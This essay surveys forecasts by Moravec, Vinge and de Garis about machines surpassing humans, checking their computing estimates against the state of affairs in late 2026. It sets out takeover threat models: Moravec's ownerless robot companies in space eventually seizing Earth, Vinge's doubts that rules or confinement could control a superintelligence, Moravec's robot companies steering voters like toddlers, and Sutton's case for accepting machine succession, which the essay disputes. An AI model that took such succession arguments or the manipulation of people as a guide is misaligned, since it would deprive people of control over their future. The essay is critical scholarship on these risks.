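# Early forecasts of humanity's fate under superintelligent machines: Moravec, Vinge and de Garis

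## Why the three expected machines to overtake people

Between 1988 and 2005, Hans Moravec, Vernor Vinge and Hugo de Garis each predicted that machines would become more intelligent than people, and asked what would then happen to humanity.

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought of intelligent machines as humanity's descendants and called them "mind children", the title of his first book on the subject (1988). *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993) sketched the future that he described at length in a second book, *Robot* (1999). Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, used "the Singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which he thought human forecasts would stop working. De Garis was a "brain builder" who directed a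 project at Xiamen University in China to assemble an artificial brain from 15,000 evolved neural-network modules. In 2001 he finished a manuscript on where such work might lead. He published it as *The Artilect War* in 2005 and presented a short version under the same title at a conference in 2008. He used "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", to mean a machine of godlike intelligence.

Moravec, Vinge and de Garis expected machines to reach what is now usually called superintelligence, far exceeding human ability in nearly every intellectual task. They differed on what would then happen to people. Moravec expected a comfortable retirement followed by replacement, Vinge saw possible outcomes ranging from extinction to kindly treatment, and de Garis expected a risk of extermination and a human war over whether to run that risk. All three based their expectation that such machines would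 arrive on an estimate of how much computing a brain does and a curve of how fast computers were catching up.

### Docile machines and domestic animals

The British statistician I. J. Good had reached the main idea decades earlier. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) imagined a machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, that was good enough to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, people would no longer need to work, and the outcome would be either Utopia or the extermination of the human race. In a single sentence, he advised giving the machines the aim of serving human beings to bring about Utopia and avoid extermination.

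In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines. People would then need to invent nothing further, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Even so, the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Vinge, who quotes the definition, thought Good had not pursued its disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

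The best-known scheme for keeping machines obedient comes from Isaac Asimov's stories, in which manufacturers build three laws into every robot: it may not harm a person or let one come to harm, it must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself where the first two laws allow. Moravec wanted an elaborate version of these laws built into the robot-run companies he foresaw. Vinge doubted that anyone would stick to them, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and human competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

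The idea that people might become the machines' animals is older than the computer. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863, the English novelist Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, predicted that humans would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably be better off for it. It is hard to tell how much of the letter is a joke, but Butler does argue that machines will look after people, much as farmers look after cattle, because they need people to feed them, repair them and make more of them. He recognized that this would hold only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which he thought remote but possible, and he closed by calling for the destruction of every machine while there was still time.

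Later versions still compared people to animals kept by machines, but they relied on luck where Butler had relied on mutual need. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about an early mobile robot, quotes Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research at MIT, on what would follow once computers had control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky also warned that built-in rules might fail, because a machine able to program itself could presumably write a program that overrides its ethical instructions, even without malice.

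Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, made a similar remark in an interview that ran in *Omni* magazine. Liversidge's *Profile of Claude Shannon* (1987) reports that he could picture a time when "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". The popular version of the quotation, in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*, adds that he is rooting for the machines, but he said that in reply to a different question, about chess computers. Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory* reports that he doubted machines "would take over". Neither he nor Minsky explained why a superior machine would keep people as pets.

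### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec started his estimate from the retina because it is the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system and because robot vision programs do a comparable job, picking out edges and movement. According to his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, the retina handles about a million small regions of the image. Each region yields about ten detections of an edge or a movement per second, or ten million a second in all. An efficient program needs at least 100 computer instructions for each detection, so the retina's work comes to about a billion instructions a second.

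He then scaled up by weight from the retina's billion instructions a second. The brain weighs 1,500 grams, 75,000 times as much as the retina's 0.02 gram of image-processing tissue, so it should need about 75 trillion instructions a second, which he rounded to 100 trillion. In 1993 he had used the same figure for the retina but only ten trillion for the brain. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the scaling, which is the shakiest step because it assumes the rest of the brain computes like the retina.

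How much does a factor of ten matter? An average supercomputer of 1993 performed about a billion operations a second, enough for one retina and 10,000 times too few for a brain by the estimate of that year. Moravec reckoned that computing power had grown a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, which amounts to doubling every two years. A thousand is 10³ and ten thousand is 10⁴, so the time needed to close the gap is

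20 years × 4/3 ≈ 27 years,

which gives a date of about 2020. The 1999 figure asks for ten times as much, and that adds 20/3, or about seven years. This is what makes the argument hard to dislodge. Someone who thinks Moravec undercounted the brain by a factor of a thousand has only bought another twenty years.

The critic has to claim a much bigger error or deny that the curve will continue. Vinge reported both possibilities from a workshop that the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. Most participants accepted Moravec's view that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that a single neuron computes far more than most researchers believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might fall short by a factor of ten billion.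 At Moravec's rate that gap would take about 67 years to close, but Vinge did not think the rate would hold that long. If the gap was that large, he expected engineers to find that they could not automate the design of ever more complex chips. Hardware performance would then level off in the early 2000s, and the Singularity might never come.

Vinge took the hardware trend from Moravec's *Mind Children* and did not estimate the brain's computing power himself, so the two forecasts should not count as independent evidence.

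De Garis made his own estimate of the brain's processing speed by counting its connections. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each connects to roughly 10⁴ others, and each connection signals at up to about 10 bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. This is fairly close to Moravec's later figure of 10¹⁴ instructions a second, because one of Moravec's instructions might add two ten-digit numbers, which involves dozens of bits.

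De Garis's forecast for the machine assumed more than Moravec's did. De Garis extended Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two, down to one bit stored on a single atom, which he expected by about 2020. A handheld object would then store a trillion trillion (10²⁴) bits. If each atom could switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ of a second), the device would process about 10³⁹ bits a second. De Garis gives the figure as roughly 10⁴⁰, which is 10²⁴ times his estimate for the brain, and he allowed an asteroid-sized artilect another factor of 10¹². Ordinary circuits at this density would explode from their own heat, so the scheme also needs "reversible" computing, which preserves information and in principle avoids generating the heat. Moravec's forecast needed an existing trend to continue for a few decades, while de Garis's needed the trend to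 continue down to the atom and several other technologies to arrive on time.

### What speed leaves out

Moravec, Vinge and de Garis all granted that a fast computer might still be unintelligent. They answered this objection differently, and the differences affect their forecast dates.

De Garis conceded the most, writing that the best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to his figure for the brain but "far from being intelligent by human standards". He thought the missing ingredient was knowledge of how the brain's circuits produce intelligence. He expected molecular-scale tools to let neuroscientists find this out, and engineers to copy the results. Since nobody could design anything so complex by hand, the engineers would use genetic algorithms, which generate many variants of a design, keep the ones that work best and repeat the process. The plan is coherent, but it ties the date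 of the artilect to progress in neuroscience, and de Garis had no curve for extrapolating that progress.

Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived through a thousand years, would arrive at a single human insight. He expected the software to be "a tricky process", with many false starts, and concluded that self-aware machines would probably arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain. That conclusion is a little hard to reconcile with his statement that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. Moravec expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, which, counted from the 1992 workshop, means between 2002 and 2032 and leaves very little time for false starts. But Vinge also considered other routes, above all intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence with computers,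 networks or implants instead of building a separate machine mind.

Moravec gave the most developed answer, because he had spent his career on robots that worked poorly. By the early 1970s programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as a college freshman, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. Moravec explained this gap by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain are highly organised for it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are, in absolute terms, bad at it. Matching human reasoning therefore takes far less computing than matching human perception. On this view, the robots of the 1990s behaved like insects because their computers had about the power of an insect's nervous system.

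Moravec thought the software would come fastest from robotics, as builders added abilities in roughly the order in which animals had acquired them. In his view, conventional AI had so far dealt with about a millionth of the problem. In 1999 he also said he would be proved wrong if particular human or animal skills continued to elude robots even after their computers could match the whole brain.

### The timetables in December 2026

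Earlier forecasters had done badly. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5. In 1970 Darrach quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Vinge mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and gave calendar dates so that he couldn't be accused of making a forecast that is always thirty years off.

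Moravec gave the most detailed schedule, with four generations of "universal robot", general-purpose machines that would do physical work the way personal computers handle data. The table gives computing power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

| Generation and dates (1993) | Power in the 1993 essay | Power in the 1999 article | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2000–2010 | 1,000 (reptile) | 5,000 (lizard) | Finding, handling and moving things in ordinary surroundings |
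| Second, 2010–2020 | 30,000 (mammal) | 100,000 (mouse) | Learning from success and failure |
| Third, 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 (primate) | 5,000,000 (monkey) | Simulating the world before acting |
| Fourth, 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 (human) | 100,000,000 (human) | Reasoning |

In his 1993 essay, Moravec gave his "human-class" robot less than a third of the computing power he attributed to a human brain. He corrected this mismatch in his 1999 article but kept the dates: a lizard-like robot for simple chores by 2010, robots with human ability by 2040, and machines ahead of people well before 2050.

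On this plan, second-generation robots should by now be at work everywhere, with the third generation coming into use. Households instead have robot vacuum cleaners, which Moravec described quite accurately in 1999, down to the docking station where they recharge and empty their dust. The person-sized machine he expected in 2010, able to do almost any simple chore, is still not an ordinary household appliance. He scheduled reasoning last, but it came first, and AI systems in late 2026 do research-level mathematics and complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

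Part of Moravec's theory was that machines would find reasoning easier than seeing and moving. This implies that reasoning should arrive early, and he did expect the reasoning programs of the 2030s to be "quite superhuman". But he was wrong about how machines would learn to reason. The systems that now reason well learned mostly from enormous quantities of human writing, without first learning to see and move in robot bodies. Their makers also built them without the account of the brain's circuits that de Garis thought necessary. Good's 1965 guess that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry" has held up better than either man's view.

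Moravec's test of his own theory can now begin seriously. A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, performs nearly 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second, several times his higher estimate for the brain. The comparison is rough because these operations are simpler than the instructions he was counting. Robots still struggle with housework in unfamiliar homes, and a lack of computing power is becoming a less convincing explanation. Perhaps he underestimated the brain's computing power, or perhaps the software for perception and movement needs more time. A few more years of failure on plentiful hardware would start to suggest that some principle is missing, a possibility for which he saw no evidence in 1999.

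Vinge's forecast window has four years left. Machines already beat nearly everyone at some intellectual tasks, and they do part of the work of building their successors, which is the beginning of the loop Good described. They do not yet far exceed people across nearly every kind of intellectual work. Vinge's forecast is therefore neither fulfilled nor refuted, and it will be settled soonest of the three.

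De Garis expected his war late in this century, so nobody can check that forecast yet, but his hardware date was wrong. A phone with a terabyte of storage holds about 10¹³ bits, about a hundred billion times fewer than the handheld device he expected around 2020. Even at Moravec's rate of a thousandfold every twenty years, phones would not reach that capacity until about 2100. The war could come sooner, since the people fighting it would only need to believe that the artilects were coming.

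## Hans Moravec: a comfortable retirement, then replacement

Moravec welcomed machines replacing humanity because he thought of them as its next generation. In *Mind Children*, he described people as passing on two inheritances, their genes and their culture, which is the growing store of information kept outside genes in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Culture still depended on human bodies, he wrote, but machines were doing more to maintain it every year. Once they could repair, reproduce and improve themselves, culture would be able to evolve without people, and human DNA would "find itself out of a job". Moravec called this a genetic takeover and the world that would follow it "postbiological".

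Moravec thought people could join the machines by moving their minds into them. Leithauser (1989), in *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*, quotes Moravec's description of the operation. A robot surgeon works through the brain of a conscious patient, layer by layer. It writes a program that imitates each layer, and the patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon connects the program permanently and removes the tissue. By the end, the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. In a slower version, a computer monitors the cable of nerves between the brain's two halves, learns how the person thinks, and takes over as the brain ages.

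The mathematician Roger Penrose (1990), in *Matter Over Mind*, a review for The New York Review of Books, found this horrific and doubted that the button would reveal a loss of awareness. A patient might well not notice losing a small piece of brain, and as more tissue is removed, less of the patient remains to notice anything. Awareness could therefore fade away while every test seemed successful. Leithauser worried instead that mortality shapes human life so thoroughly that an immortal human might not be human at all.

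### A pension from birth

Most people would presumably not have the operation, at least at first, and Moravec planned for them in *The Age of Robots*. He started with an imagined economy in which robots have taken over farming and manufacturing, and people earn their living by entertaining and serving one another. People still buy food and goods from the automated industries, but robots buy no entertainment, so the money does not come back to people. In the extreme case, the robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford.

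Shareholders would still collect dividends and spend them, which would leave a small class of hereditary owners and a large population competing to serve them. Moravec expected the majority to vote this arrangement out. James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen shares in trusts that owned the automated industries. Moravec preferred to build on Social Security, the American state pension. The government would fund it by taxing robot companies and lower the retirement age as jobs disappeared, eventually to birth. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told Dike Blair that redistribution was the only answer, "despite my free-market reflexes", because even the hardest-working person could not compete with the machines.

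Moravec did not think idleness would make people miserable. He cited hunter-gatherers in good climates, who could get several days' food in an afternoon, and the citizens of Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, who lived contentedly on oil revenue and foreign labour. These examples show that people can be happy without needing to work, but they are less reassuring about security, because the foreign workers in the Gulf were never more capable than the states that employed them.

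Without the tax, people would not survive. Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quotes a passage from *Robot* in which Moravec compares humans to the marsupials of South America. When the Panama isthmus rose and joined the Americas, mammals from the north eliminated almost all the marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, robot industries competing for matter, energy and space would drive prices beyond human reach, and people would die out because they could not afford to live, even if no robot wished them harm. Taxation gives humanity "some breathing room", perhaps for a long while.

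But a company that can operate anywhere can choose a place with low taxes. Moravec expected poor countries to attract robot industries this way, and communities that taxed too heavily to lose their companies and learn to want less. He told Blair that international rules would have to protect countries that could not protect themselves. The pension therefore requires governments to cooperate over tax, which they have never found easy, for as long as people depend on it.

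### Law inside the company

Moravec's first safeguard was to deny robots the vote, which he called one of the very few advantages humans would keep. He had few qualms about enslaving superior minds. Enslaving a person takes force and indoctrination, he wrote, but an engineer can build a robot that enjoys servitude.

He then proposed building the law into the companies themselves. A robot company's mind would combine powerful modules that plan and simulate with much simpler ones that score each possible outcome as good or bad. Engineers would write the law, perhaps the entire body of corporate law, into the scoring modules, with weightings to settle conflicts between provisions. A company built this way would have no desire to cheat and would willingly cease to exist to stay within the law. Moravec expected some "creative interpretations" early on, and wanted a period of tuning to deal with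 them. The simple scoring modules would, however, have to recognise harmful plans devised by far cleverer planning modules.

Accident or malice might still produce a rogue company, so the built-in law would include police clauses. These would make lawful companies act together against the rogue, by refusing it services or using force. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and make overgrown companies split into competitors.

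These laws would not bind a person who became a machine. Moravec therefore wanted people on Earth to improve their health, intelligence and lifespan only within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up the vote, the pension, police protection, legal standing as a human being and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a homestead in space, and complete freedom there. He thought voters might let people hedge by leaving behind a copy of themselves, psychologically adjusted to prefer staying.

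### Why the retirement ends

The companies also expand into space. High taxes on large or dangerous facilities would make research on Earth expensive, while the asteroids offer sunlight, raw material and isolation. A small "seed" colony could land on one and grow into a plant of almost any size. As long as the parent company survives, the plant remains subject to Earth's laws and the demands of customers there.

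But Moravec's system relies on competition to keep companies in check, so some will fail. When a parent company goes bankrupt, its research division carries on in space without an owner. Moravec called these ownerless divisions, together with the former humans, "Exes". An ex-company still has its built-in laws, which ex-humans never had, but it rarely meets a situation that triggers them, and it keeps redesigning itself with no voters to correct the result. The rule that keeps Earth safe therefore sends the most ambitious minds into space, where nobody can restrain them.

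The Exes compete there. Moravec expected them to use foresight to settle most conflicts through bargains and mergers, but if one fell behind its neighbours, another would probably eat it and use its matter, energy and useful thoughts. He added that this might be the routine fate of people who "dally too long on slow Earth". Some might negotiate the terms of their absorption in advance, like students meeting company recruiters.

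In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 *Wired* interview, Charles Platt objected to Moravec that the police clauses were a second set of rules to repair the failure of the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He thought everything would depend on how people crafted the machines and their laws, and that this would occupy the best minds of the 21st century.

Yet good design on Earth would only postpone humanity's end. Moravec expected the minds in space to develop faster than the regulated ones on Earth and eventually to want Earth for themselves. He told Platt that he doubted humanity would "last long under these conditions", though he believed the takeover would be "swift and painless". In 1993 he had suggested extending the police clauses into a planetary defence, but the regulations would make its defenders develop more slowly than the attackers. He put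 the probability of his whole projection at 50 percent or more.

### Re-created out of historical interest

Moravec did not think this would be the end of us. The machines would take an interest in humans for the same reason that humans study the origin of life, and they would have so much computing power that re-creating human civilisation, down to the atom, would use very little of it. He suggested with some amusement that they could save space by compressing away whatever they considered unimportant.

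In *Mind Children* and the Platt interview, Moravec had the machines get this information by running physics backwards from the present to work out the past. Penrose called this "a total misconception", because nobody could ever measure the present state of the world accurately enough, however good the computer. An excerpt from the manuscript that became *Robot*, printed with Blair's interview, describes a method that avoids this objection. A bubble of "cyberspace", matter converted entirely to computing, expands through the solar system and beyond, recording everything it meets as it consumes it. People caught in it might go on living as simulations without noticing. This could preserve whoever was alive when the bubble arrived, but not people who had died long before.

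Platt then pointed out that our own world might be such a simulation. "Of course," Moravec replied. The machines would re-create this period many times, and the original happened at most once. If there are *N* re-creations, and nobody inside can tell them from the original, then the chance of living in the original is

1 / (*N* + 1),

which for a thousand re-creations is about one in a thousand. Moravec concluded that the chance of things being as they seem was "essentially negligible".

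The arithmetic is sound if *N* is large and simulated people are conscious. Moravec took consciousness for granted because he identified a person with a pattern of information that any suitable machine could run. His large *N* is a guess about how often future minds would re-create human history, though by his own account he could barely imagine how those minds would live. If they re-created it only once, the odds that this is the original would be even, and if they never did, this is the original and no one can hope to be re-created.

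### Voters and toddlers

In the meantime, Moravec thought, the retired population's main job as voters would be to protect its pension. He also expected companies competing for customers to build ever more accurate models of human psychology and end up steering people with subtle cues, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He presented this as a consequence of marketing and did not connect it with elections, but the customers are also the voters. A company that can steer what they buy can probably steer what they think about a tax rise or an amendment to the built-in laws.

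Competition does not solve this. Companies selling rival products might expose one another's tricks, but all of them gain from a lower tax, and they can push voters the same way without colluding. A ban on political manipulation would have to distinguish it from advice. That would be hard in a world where, as Moravec told Platt, a loving household robot explains to its owner why he should not do what he wants to do.

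The best defence of the scheme is that companies with the law properly built in would want to pay. But the pension then depends on the machines' values, and the vote adds little. The vote matters most when those values have gone wrong, and in that case people have to outmanoeuvre machines far more capable than they are.

Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, already had a similar fear when he read *Robot*. He had been disturbed by a passage on how people might gradually come to depend so much on machines' decisions that switching the machines off "would amount to suicide", and then to learn that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had written it. He found Moravec's book "surprisingly supportive" of Kaczynski's argument. In Moravec's world, people could still legally dissolve any company, but they would be less and less able to judge when to do so or to live with the result.

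### Decency among Exes

Moravec argued that the Exes would behave well. He thought former humans would probably stay decent, since nobody would choose to become a psychopath, and former companies would keep much of their corporate law. He also expected reputation to discourage cheating. A person can keep track of about two hundred others, but an Ex could remember billions forever. Cheats would therefore struggle to find partners, while trustworthy entities would prosper from exchange and joint ventures.

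This is a good argument about how Exes would treat each other, but it applies much less to people on Earth. By then, people would have nothing to sell that an Ex could not make better, so an Ex that took their planet would lose no trade. It would suffer only if other Exes objected, perhaps because they saw its treatment of the helpless as evidence of its character. That is possible, but minds that can inspect each other's designs would not need such indirect evidence. Moravec evidently did not count on such objections either, since he expected the Exes to take Earth despite their good behavior.

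The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a deeper problem in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), though he cites Moravec only in a note and was not replying to him. He asked what kinds of mind unrestrained competition would favour. In one of his scenarios, people who have become software outsource more and more of their mental functions to specialised modules, because those who insist on doing their own arithmetic or making their own decisions fall behind. Eventually no one is conscious. The economy might be immensely productive and contain structures far more intricate than any today, but no one would be there to benefit. In another scenario, the minds stay conscious but do only repetitive work, since humour, love and play no longer help anyone compete.

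Bostrom argued that nothing guarantees a good outcome. He did not claim that either scenario would happen, and he had no objection to silicon minds as such. Moravec expected the principles at the core of each Ex, its "constitution", to evolve by Darwinian selection, and he trusted the result to be diverse and interesting. But he gave no reason why consciousness or friendship should survive selection in every environment. Bostrom thought that if competition did lead to a terrible outcome, only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could prevent it. Moravec's antitrust clauses are instead meant to maintain a world of many competitors, which guards against tyranny but leaves nobody able to stop the competition.

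### Is it extinction if they are our children?

When Platt spoke of humanity's demise, Moravec rejected the word. He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before it. He used the same comparison in *Robot*. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a summary of the book, quotes him as saying that intelligent machines will learn our skills, share our goals and values, and so be "children of our minds".

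Moravec compares the machines to our children, but children don't kill the parents they replace. Parents die of old age, and would have died without children too. In Moravec's forecast, the people on Earth are healthy, long-lived and comfortable when their machine descendants arrive to take the planet. The comparison can explain why someone might be glad to have such descendants, but it doesn't show that they have a right to take the planet while people are still living on it.

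It also leaves out consent. When Platt asked about people who did not want this future, Moravec first said that they would get used to it. He then argued that the market would impose nothing, because people would choose to buy a housecleaning robot, then one that learns, then one that seems to be conscious. But buying a cleaning robot is not agreeing to the end of the species, and people who refuse to buy one meet the same end. Moravec's better argument was that natural disasters will sooner or later overwhelm a purely biological humanity. That is a strong reason to want descendants who can live elsewhere, but it does not require anyone to give up Earth.

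Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, objected to this whole way of thinking and, according to Platt, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, explained himself a few years later to Bernhard Pörksen in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*. He thought Moravec and the Nazis shared a contempt for human beings as they are and a fantasy of a perfect replacement, though he did not think Moravec was a Nazi or expect superior robots soon. He argued that once people accept that a human is nothing but an information processor, they lose their reverence for human life and its end comes to seem bearable. The comparison is unfair to Moravec, who wanted the entire human race to retire in luxury. But Weizenbaum was right that Moravec's equanimity depends on believing that only the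 information matters.

Penrose doubted that the machines Moravec expected to succeed us would be conscious. If computation alone does not produce consciousness, as the philosopher John Searle held, then machines might outperform people and take over, leaving the planet "ruled by insentient robots". Penrose believed that human thought involves something no computer can reproduce, so machines would never achieve genuine understanding and people would stay in charge. That argument is harder to rely on now that AI systems do research-level mathematics. One can still argue that they do it without understanding, but then a lack of understanding will not stop them from overtaking people, and the remaining worry is that insentient machines will rule.

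People who build AI have since joined the dispute. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which machines learn from rewards), quoted Moravec's advice to "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He argued in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession was inevitable because no single authority runs the world, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. The economist Robin Hanson has revived the phrase "mind children" for a gentler argument. He argues that our biological descendants will also come to have values we would find strange, so it is inconsistent to dread the same thing in artificial ones.

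Hanson's comparison works only if the machines inherit something worth passing on. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that they won't, because current training methods would give a superintelligence goals that nobody chose and that have no place for people. Even if every step of Sutton's argument is correct, it establishes only who will hold power, not whether anyone should help them get it. People could also try to change the situation his first step describes. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The requirement for public support would give people a say in whether superintelligence is developed, a decision Moravec left to the market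 for cleaning robots.

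## Vernor Vinge: from extinction to kindly treatment

Moravec described life after the machines' takeover in detail, including the terms on which one mind might absorb another. Vinge thought nobody could forecast that far. In a 1983 opinion piece for *Omni*, quoted in Slashdot's *Vernor Vinge, Father of the Tech Singularity, Has Died At Age 79* (2024), he compared the arrival of greater intelligences to the centre of a black hole. Physicists call such a place a singularity because their equations stop working there. Vinge developed the idea ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and, despite his doubts about forecasting, listed several possible fates for humanity.

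### Four routes to an opaque wall

Vinge thought greater-than-human intelligence might arrive in four ways. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network, together with its users, might wake up as a single mind. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair would count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Having several routes made him more confident, but they could all fail together because three of them depend on better hardware. In notes added in 2003 and published in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he conceded that the biological route also depends on it indirectly.

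Vinge's argument that forecasts would fail starts from how fast different creatures solve problems. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, which tests a change by whether the animals that have it live or die. People can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster. He thought that machines able to do this much faster still would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals, and would then build better machines. Developments that people had expected in a million years might then come within a century.

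Vinge thought that speed alone would make the future hard to predict, and that the minds in charge would also be beyond our understanding. He wrote that science fiction writers had already noticed the problem when their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall across the future". In a 1995 *Wired* interview quoted by Elon University, he called things beyond that point "completely unknowable".

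This gap in understanding also explains his remark about rabbits and tools. Rabbits cannot direct people because they have no idea what people are doing. But rabbits did not design people, and a machine's designers at least have a chance to choose its first aims. Vinge partly accepted this, writing that people are "the initiators" and can make some outcomes less hostile than others. He added that, as with starting an avalanche, it may be unclear which push would help.

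### Why he thought nobody could stop it

Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids an advance only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thought this would hold even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it.

That is hard to reconcile with Vinge's comparison with rabbits. If nobody can use a superintelligence as a tool, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and governments that understood this would have a strong reason to enforce a ban together. The argument from competition works better for the steps leading up to the Singularity, because each step helps the country that takes it, and people may not know which step is the last. Vinge expected the event to surprise even the researchers who caused it. Competition can therefore explain why countries would keep approaching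 the danger, but it doesn't show that they would continue if they knew where the danger began.

In 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a leading voice for stopping AI development, argued that the Singularity was both good and practically certain. Vinge replied that he also felt the pull of this combination, but that it had driven many successful ideologies, whether or not their claims were true. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) objects that technology's "prophets" now present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. Vinge had no company to promote, but his essay makes it easier for others to make these claims.

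Competition was also Vinge's reason for rejecting built-in rules such as Asimov's laws, which he thought would make a machine less capable than unrestricted rivals. The strength of this objection depends on how much the rules would reduce a machine's ability, which he did not estimate. Some rules might even help a machine compete, since buyers want one that does what they ask. He also doubted that physical confinement would hold a mind far more capable than its keepers. Still, he found the dream of an obedient machine wonderful. He imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free.

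### The fates on his list

Vinge wrote that the post-human era could be "pretty bad", and the first possibility he gave was the physical extinction of the human race. He then cited Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, or building things atom by atom. Drexler had suggested that, given all that such technology could do, governments might decide they no longer needed citizens.

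Vinge gave this only a sentence, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. Governments depend on their people for taxes, labour and soldiers, so even harsh rulers have some reason to keep them alive and reasonably healthy. If machines supplied all of these, a government could neglect its people without harming itself. This could happen even if the machines were perfectly obedient, so solving the problem of controlling them would not prevent it.

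Vinge suggested that extinction might be better than a future in which minds of about human ability work as parts of a device or a larger mind. A superintelligence would probably have many parts, and some of them might be minds of this kind. Some of these minds might only process signals. Others might be very like us, but so devoted to a single task that a person like that today would be put in a mental hospital. They might be the closest thing to humans in the new world, though they need not be flesh-and-blood people, and Vinge did not predict that anyone would turn living people into them. Unlike the unconscious modules in Bostrom's scenario, some would be self-aware, so they could presumably suffer. Vinge got the idea by thinking about how people treat animals, and he still took it seriously in his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, where he thought plenty of unpleasant jobs would probably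 remain for minds of about human intelligence.

At the other end of the list, Vinge asked what people would want if they could design the Singularity. He thought they would want humans to become their own successors, with the memory of where they came from to temper any injustice. People who chose to remain unchanged would receive kindly treatment, and perhaps "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Their position would resemble that of Moravec's retired voters, whom companies steer like toddlers. Moravec thought of this as a side effect of marketing, but Vinge included it among the best outcomes we could hope for.

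### When kindness would pay

One possible reason for a superintelligence to treat us kindly is the "Meta-Golden Rule": treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors. Vinge remembered hearing of it in the 1960s and attributed it to Good. He never found the source, and was still looking when he annotated the essay in 2003.

The ordinary Golden Rule often pays because the person you help can help you later. People would have little to offer a superintelligence, so its reward would have to come from someone else, a still greater mind that it might one day meet. Suppose that sparing people costs the machine *c*, and that it would gain *b* from being treated well by its superior instead of badly. Let *p* be the probability that it meets a superior which finds out how it behaved and treats it accordingly. Sparing us then pays if

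*p* × *b* > *c*.

A mind with the whole solar system to use might give up very little by leaving people the Earth. If what it gave up were worth a millionth of what it stood to lose, *p* would only have to exceed one in a million.

The superior would need its own reason to care how the machine treats people, since they mean even less to it than to the machine. It might, for example, expect to meet a superior in turn. A mind that knew it was at the top would not have this reason. The mind below it could work this out and would then have no reason either, and so on down the chain to the machine deciding whether to spare us. The rule therefore gives a selfish mind a reason to be kind only if it cannot be sure that there is no superior who cares. Moravec's argument about simulations might create that doubt, because a machine that accepted the argument could never rule out being watched, though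 it would still have to guess what the watchers wanted.

Vinge admitted that the payoff was "so hard to articulate", and that most of his friends did not believe in the rule. He thought that people's ability to follow it would be some evidence that such kindness is possible in our universe. Factory farming suggests that people do not follow it, which is a bad sign by his reasoning.

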